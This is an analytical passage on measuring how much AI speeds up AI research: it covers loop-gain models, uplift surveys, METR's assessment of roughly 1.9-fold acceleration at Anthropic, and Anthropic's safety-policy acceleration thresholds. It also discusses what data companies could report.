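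Uplift for researchers also overstates how much the company's overall research speeds up. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5. Under the same rule, Anthropic's fourfold uplift in the calibration becomes a 2.1-fold rise in research effort, and the loop gain drops from 0.56 to 0.31.

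### How much work companies give to AI

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from several leading companies that AI writes most of their new code. That share was a useful indicator while it was rising from 10% to 50%, but it can't go above 100%, and a company could reach 100% without doing better research.

Other figures describe larger pieces of work. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the prime minister about AI research, using data from the companies. Inc. Russia reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing almost six eight-hour days of agent work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. These figures show that AI's role is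 growing very quickly, but they don't measure the value of the work. Six days of agent work might replace six days of a good researcher's time, or consist mainly of attempts that a good researcher wouldn't have made.

A more informative indicator is whether AI makes good research decisions, since judgment may be the last thing people contribute to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Favaro and Clark in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at such decisions 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. On benchmarks, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but they do badly at complex debugging.

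The letter contains one number that can go directly into the calibration. In September, the agents that OpenAI's researchers used would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, at the prices OpenAI charges customers and leaving out stock awards. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions,

m = γ × S

where *S* is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and γ compares the benefit of smarter AI researchers with the benefit of more of them. Older data suggest that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 when capability is e^ECI. With γ at 0.3, passing the threshold would take about half of all research spending. With γ at 0.15, even spending the whole budget on AI researchers wouldn't quite be enough.

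By an older estimate, salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If OpenAI spends one unit on pay, two on other research costs and two on agents, *S* is 40% and the loop gain is between 0.39 and 0.78. The 40% is probably too high, because agents cost OpenAI less to run than it charges for them and researchers receive a lot of stock. The estimate is very rough, but it roughly agrees with the one based on uplift without relying on anyone's opinion of their own productivity.

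### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring progress directly avoids having to estimate research output from AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and they interviewed around fifteen staff. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic for its analysis.

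*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of the data. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, spending on agents, code output, internal surveys, and documents about autonomous research. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

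METR's central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

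The interval covers statistical error but not the choices METR had to make. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. Including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's early models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

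Most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Some of the team disagreed, and the majority wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

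That 80% is a judgment, complicated by the fact that METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Reasoning models are a plausible cause, although METR's public summary doesn't single them out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method can speed up progress for everyone even if AI isn't helping with the research.

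METR also says the doubling could be too high, because AECI measures tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. It could also be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became.

In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated their own uplift at about 12x, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual uplift isn't the same as company-wide uplift. The polls still illustrate how much the choice of period matters. A doubling of research effort meets the 15% condition if the new model is less than 4.5 ECI points better than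 Mythos 5, so the most recent step might be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration even if the average response since early 2025 is too weak.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that people have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar concession in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that publishing the causes would give others a roadmap. He may be right, but the 80% figure, which matters most for recursive self-improvement, still has the least public evidence behind it.

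### Why twice the pace isn't self-sustaining acceleration

A doubled pace sounds as if it should push the calibrated loop gain above 1, but it doesn't have to. Suppose staff, chips and training compute keep growing at steady rates, and *G* is the loop gain. If better algorithms act like more compute, capability eventually improves at

pace = (pace without feedback)/(1 − G)

This is the formula for the linear amplifier, with growth rates in place of signals. A loop gain of 0.5 doubles the pace, and the calibrated 0.56 would multiply it by 2.3. METR's 1.9 implies a loop gain of 0.47, and its range of 1.3 to 3 implies 0.23 to 0.67. If AI accounts for only 80% of the increase, the 1.9 implies 0.38. At any of these loop gains, progress would slow down if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing, so the acceleration wouldn't be self-sustaining.

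But the formula applies only after the pace has settled, and with a loop gain above 1 the pace also doubles on its way up. For example, suppose λ and β are both 0.5, research inputs triple each year while training compute grows 4.5-fold, and AI's help begins all at once. With a loop gain of 0.56, the pace reaches 1.9 times its old level after about 29 months and levels off at 2.3 times. With a loop gain of 1.2, it reaches 1.9 times in about eight months and keeps rising.

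Anthropic's pace rose within about a year, which is between the two. But AI's help arrived gradually, and something else contributed at the start, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of loop Anthropic has. We would learn more from another year of the same measurement than from making this one more precise. If inputs kept growing as before and the pace levelled off, the loop gain would probably be below 1.

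METR's result does give one reason to revise the calibration upwards. The return to research was calculated as g_A/g_R, which assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate. If that growth is accelerating, λg_R is larger than βg_A, so the true return is higher than the ratio. The estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic progress also comes from a study published in 2024. If training compute didn't cause the acceleration, algorithms and data must have improved much faster since then. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year throughout, a 1.9-fold rise in the overall pace would take algorithmic progress from 3x to about 31x a year. That figure is high enough to raise doubts about the assumptions, including whether AECI points still correspond to compute as they used to.

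METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. Without such bottlenecks, the feedback loop could strengthen more easily, but that wouldn't mean its strength had already passed 1.

### The choice of scale

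What counts as "twice as fast" also depends on the scale. If ECI scores rise by 15 points every year, growth on the index is linear. On the scale e^ECI, which Cunningham and colleagues use, the same models improve exponentially, by a factor of about 3.3 million a year. Nobody thinks AI becomes three million times as capable each year in any ordinary sense. Ord warns that a singularity can come from the choice of measure. A milder form of the same problem arises here, because a forecaster can turn linear growth into exponential growth without any new data.

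The loop gain is the same on both scales, but comparisons of pace can change. Suppose the index rises by 15 points each year, from 100 to 115 and then to 130. If someone reports the square of the index instead, the yearly gains are 3,225 and 3,675, so progress appears to accelerate by 14%.

METR can say that Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast only if it treats a point gained at the top of the index as equal to one gained lower down. There is some justification for this, because multiplying training compute by a given factor has added about the same number of points over many orders of magnitude. A point therefore corresponds to a fixed percentage increase in compute, and 1.9 means that Anthropic's models are improving as if their training compute were growing at 1.9 times the old rate. It doesn't imply that the models are becoming useful, or dangerous, 1.9 times as fast.

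### What companies could report

Sarma and colleagues find that no leading company systematically reports how much of its research AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in its models began as an AI's idea. Cunningham and colleagues ask for measures closer to the equation: growth in algorithmic efficiency inside companies, the share of technical advances that came from AI, and how research spending is divided between people, experiments, data and AI researchers.

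Some of this information would be easy to collect. A company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If only doubling both would help much, researchers and compute are complements. METR's survey team also recommends asking managers about the value of their teams' work, because managers can judge it better than the people doing it.

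The most useful experiment would randomly assign research teams an older or a newer model. Existing trials compare AI with no AI, which measures the total uplift. The loop gain depends on how much that uplift grows with capability, which only a comparison between models can measure. Detecting a 15% difference between models one ECI point apart would take a great many teams. If the models were eight points apart, the threshold would correspond to a difference of about 240%, so even a small experiment could show whether the response was anywhere near it. Each team would also need the same compute, or the test would confuse the effect of better AI with the effect of more chips.

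The *Technical primer* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published alongside its letter describes how companies use AI to build AI and considers what evidence would help governments and the public follow this work. According to Inc. Russia, AISI also plans to propose voluntary standards for how open companies should be about automated research. Much of the data in the letter comes from the companies' own assessments, so standards that let others check those assessments would be more useful than more figures.

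### Acceleration thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of the company's progress. In April 2026, the company wrote that it was "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. In August, its public risk report described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the report was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

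METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The data can't show whether they had, because the threshold of 2 is well inside the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 and counts only the acceleration that AI causes. If the pace rose by 90% and AI was responsible for 80% of that, AI contributed a factor of between 1.6 and 1.7, depending on how one divides the increase.

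The threshold also applies if Anthropic only expects such a speedup. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements take months and the pace may be rising in the meantime. However, the threshold concerns the pace of progress, so a company could meet it with a loop gain of about 0.5.
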